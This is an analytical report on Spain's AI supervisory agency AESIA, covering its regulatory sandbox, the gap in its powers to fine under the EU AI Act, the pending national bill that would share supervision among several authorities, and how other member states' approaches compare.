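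That approval came under Belgium's presidency, after Artigas had left office. Belgium had to finish the text while several governments, including France's and Germany's, pressed for looser rules on the most powerful models. Germany announced its support on 30 January 2024. France followed after obtaining regular updates of the computing threshold and a reference to business secrets in the act's introductory recitals. The ambassadors approved the deal unanimously on 2 February, with few last-minute changes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

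The Parliament voted for the act in March 2024, and ministers adopted it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Spanish government had presented AESIA in A Coruña six weeks earlier.

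## How Spain presented AESIA as a model, and what followed

After Artigas left office, the Spanish government continued to cite the agency and the sandbox she had started as evidence of Spain's leadership in AI regulation.

### First in Europe, and an example for Europe

The government had wanted since 2022 to make Spain the first EU country with an agency of this kind. Artero Muñoz and Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, two officials from the Secretariat of State, wrote in *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial* that AESIA would also become a "centre of reference and analysis on AI" before it began to supervise anyone, and would boost Spain's leadership and competitiveness.

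In November 2023 the government issued a decree that set up the sandbox and provided for guides based on companies' experience with the draft AI Act. Spain could share these guides with the Commission for use in European guidance, with the bodies writing technical standards, and with the public.

Spain was the first EU country to set up an AI supervisory agency, and AESIA existed in law eleven months before the AI Act entered into force. This was partly because the draft Act let other governments wait for the final text and then give the work to existing regulators. For AESIA to be a model, other governments would also need to copy its design, or at least use the guides.

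Ministers rarely made this distinction. In December 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública called AESIA a "pioneering institution in Europe" in *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025). In May 2026, the digital minister, Óscar López, described Spain as "the world leader in the regulation of AI", citing studies by Stanford University and Microsoft, among others. According to the government's slides from the same month, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), Stanford ranked Spain seventh in the world for progress in AI. That ranking does not measure how well a country regulates AI.

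### How the sandbox worked

Much of Spain's claim to be a model rested on the sandbox, which was supposed to produce something other countries could use. The Spanish government launched it with Commissioner Breton in June 2022, expecting the first companies to take part in spring 2023 and the guides to appear during Spain's Council presidency. The draft Act encouraged member states to run such programmes, and Spain's was the first linked to it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*.

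By spring 2023 the programme still had no legal basis. The competition authority (CNMC) received the draft decree for review only on 5 July, according to its *Informe sobre el PRD que establece un entorno controlado de pruebas* (2023). The caretaker cabinet approved the decree on 7 November, and it took effect on 10 November, the day France and Germany asked the presidency to withdraw its plan for foundation models.

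BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) allowed companies and public bodies to apply if they were resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there or were applying as part of a group led by a Spanish organisation. Each could enter one high-risk system, general-purpose system or foundation model. The system had to be close to launch, or already on sale and undergoing substantial changes. An organisation that used a system could join only together with the provider. The decree excluded military systems and systems that manipulated people subliminally, exploited vulnerable groups, carried out harmful social scoring or, with some exceptions, identified people live in public places for law enforcement.

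Participants would first receive preliminary guides and technical specifications. They would then adapt their systems to the requirements for high-risk AI and assess their own compliance. Their plans for monitoring the system after its sale would also be evaluated. They would suggest improvements to the guides, which the Secretariat of State would revise and publish. AESIA already existed in law, but the decree put the Secretariat in charge.

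Companies took part without payment, and their self-assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox. A medical device maker, for instance, would still have needed any certificate required by medical device law. The main benefits were free advice and an early look at the rules.

The programme also favoured companies that were already inclined to comply, because officials scored applicants partly on how explainable their algorithm was and how well they matched Spain's Charter of Digital Rights. A guide that works for these companies may be less useful to one with an opaque system and no compliance staff.

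The rules the companies were to test were also soon out of date. The decree used the Council's draft of November 2022 as its reference, but in December, a month after the decree took effect, the negotiators agreed on a different text. That deal also put the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, so the Commission, rather than AESIA, would apply anything Spain learned from testing them.

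### What the sandbox delivered

| | Promise | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Spring 2023 | Twelve projects chosen in April 2025 |
| Guides | During the presidency, July to December 2023 | Sixteen, published after the presidency and available by June 2026 |
| Reference text | Council draft of November 2022 | Final AI Act |
| Result | Evidence-based guides and a report on good practice | Guides published; eleven systems completed the programme by June 2026 |

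Part of the delay was useful. If the sandbox had started on time, companies would have spent months adapting to requirements that the negotiators were still changing. By April 2025, participants could work with the final text of the law. But Spain had promised guides during its presidency, and it had none from the sandbox to show the other governments during the negotiations.

The programme received 44 applications, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Participants received training and advice, then their systems were analysed and adapted, and finally checked against the AI Act. At the closing event on 12 June 2026, Secretary of State María González Veracruz gave diplomas to the teams behind the eleven systems and argued that the sandbox had shown that "it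 is possible to innovate while we regulate".

Eleven systems are enough to find confusing passages in a guide but too few to show that regulation does not hold back innovation, especially since every participant had volunteered. The guides, which anyone can read on AESIA's website, are the more substantial result. They explain the high-risk requirements in practical terms while companies wait for the European technical standards.

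There is less evidence of their influence abroad. The Commission worked with Spain on the sandbox, and staff from its AI Office attended the closing event. The ministry described the programme as open to other member states, but its account of the event does not name any that joined or adopted the guides. The Commission's interest is a good sign for Spain, but its attendance does not show that it has based European guidance on the sandbox's results.

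### Whether AESIA can impose fines

A regulator that others might copy also needs to enforce the law. El Plural's September 2026 press article *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* reported that AESIA had had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to 35 million euros, but the legal texts suggest that it had not.

The date probably comes from the AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025. That chapter sets maximum fines, including 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, but it leaves each member state to write its own penalty rules. Spain had not adopted its rules by then.

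In Spain, only a law passed by parliament can define offences, set penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. The government confirmed this in its bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), and in the accompanying press release, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). AESIA's statute cannot do this because it is a cabinet decree. The two laws that authorised the agency's creation cannot do it for breaches of the AI Act, because parliament passed them in 2021 and 2022, before the Act was adopted.

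AESIA therefore cannot fine companies under the AI Act until the bill becomes law. The cabinet approved the bill on 26 May 2026. On 8 June, the governing body of the lower house, the Congress of Deputies, sent it to the economy committee and gave members until 30 June to propose amendments. It was still in committee in August, according to a dossier by the Congress's documentation service. As an organic law, it needs an absolute majority in the lower house, which the governing parties do not have on their own.

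The gap matters because the Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Spain's constitution forbids retroactive penalties, so a company that used a banned system before the new law took effect would probably escape a fine from AESIA.

AESIA's power to inspect companies is less clear. Its statute gives it any inspection powers that EU law assigns to it, and the AI Act assigns such powers to market surveillance authorities. But only the bill formally names AESIA as one of these authorities and lists the systems it would oversee. Until the bill becomes law, a company that refused an inspection could reasonably argue that AESIA lacked the power to conduct it.

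### AESIA's record and its role under the bill

AESIA is not publicly known to have issued any fines under the AI Act, and there is no published count of its complaints or inspections up to December 2026. Its visible work has been the guides and preparations for further sandboxes. Alberto Gago replaced its first director, Ignasi Belda, after only eighteen months.

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, was more visibly active. In September 2026 it warned a company about a tool the company might introduce to screen and assess CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA*, 2026). Two weeks later it warned two town councils about plans for video surveillance with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). Hiring is one of the fields the bill assigns to AESIA. The AEPD could act without waiting for the bill because it already had powers under data protection law.

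Under the bill, AESIA would oversee AI in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services, and enforce the bans on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in education. It would also run the national sandbox that the AI Act requires, serve as Spain's single contact point and receive complaints from the public. People who complained would not automatically become parties to a case. Companies would face fines up to the Act's maximum, but public bodies would receive only warnings and orders to correct the problem.

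Even so, AESIA would share the work with many others:

| Area | Authority under the bill |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services | AESIA |
| Migration and border control, most biometric identification outside policing and the courts | Data protection authorities |
| Policing and the courts | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Credit scoring by financial firms | Bank of Spain or the securities regulator |
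| Life and health insurance | Insurance directorate |
| AI in products such as toys and medical devices | Existing product authorities |

The government chose this decentralised system so that supervisors would have expertise in their fields. The reason is sensible, and the AI Act itself points to financial and product regulators for some of these areas. But the system is far from the single national supervisor anticipated in AESIA's 2023 statute.

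The division also reflects the criticism of AESIA's ties to the government. According to the bill's preamble, the data protection agency and the judicial council were chosen because the AI Act requires supervisors of AI in policing, borders and justice to have a special degree of independence. AESIA would have been hard to fit into that role because its president is the Secretary of State. The bill also requires the government to adapt AESIA's legal form within six months of the law's approval so that it can carry out its functions properly, but does not specify whether this means making it more independent.

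### The delay of the high-risk duties

Even with a sanctions law, AESIA would have had little to enforce in its main fields in 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

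The delay improved the timing of Spain's guides. Under the original timetable, the sandbox would have closed seven weeks before companies had to comply with the requirements it was testing. Companies now have almost eighteen months, which is close to the period of voluntary preparation that Artigas argued for in June 2023, although they have it because the EU changed the deadline.

The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, which the ministry attributes to a Spanish initiative with French support. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under the bill, AESIA would enforce the ban by default until the cabinet named another authority. When the ban was added, Spain had not yet given AESIA a legal basis for fining companies that sold prohibited systems.

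### What other member states did

Most governments did not copy AESIA. The early comparison of 14 national systems had already found that they relied mainly on existing institutions, and the larger countries kept doing so. Italy's AI law of September 2025 names two existing agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity. The German government planned to give the leading role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks.

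AESIA's design may still be sound despite these choices. A telecoms or cybersecurity regulator already has inspectors, lawyers and experience of contested decisions, while a new agency has to recruit them. But a dedicated agency can concentrate on AI and does not have to compete with an older regulator's other work for money and attention. Spain's record so far illustrates the difficulty of starting from nothing better than the benefits of specialisation, because AESIA has not yet had the powers to demonstrate those benefits.

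Ireland came closest to Spain's approach. In July 2025 it designated its national authorities, and in June 2026 its government introduced a bill to create an AI Office of Ireland, according to the dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados. The Irish office would be an independent statutory body, whereas AESIA belongs to a ministry. The bill would also amend the laws governing the central bank and the communications and consumer protection regulators, which suggests these bodies would keep a substantial role in enforcement. In 2024, Poland's government proposed a new AI commission in a draft law. Neither case shows that Spain's example was decisive, since a government could reach the same idea from the AI Act's requirements for expertise and coordination.

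Spain also lost its head start on legislation. Germany adopted its implementing law on 28 July 2026, with provisions on authorities, sandboxes and penalties that took account of the EU's new deadlines. Spain's bill was still in committee in August. Spain was not unusually late, since France and Ireland had not finished their legislation either and the Italian government was still preparing a decree on its authorities' powers. But Germany had penalty rules in place first, even though Spain had created its agency almost three years before the German law passed.
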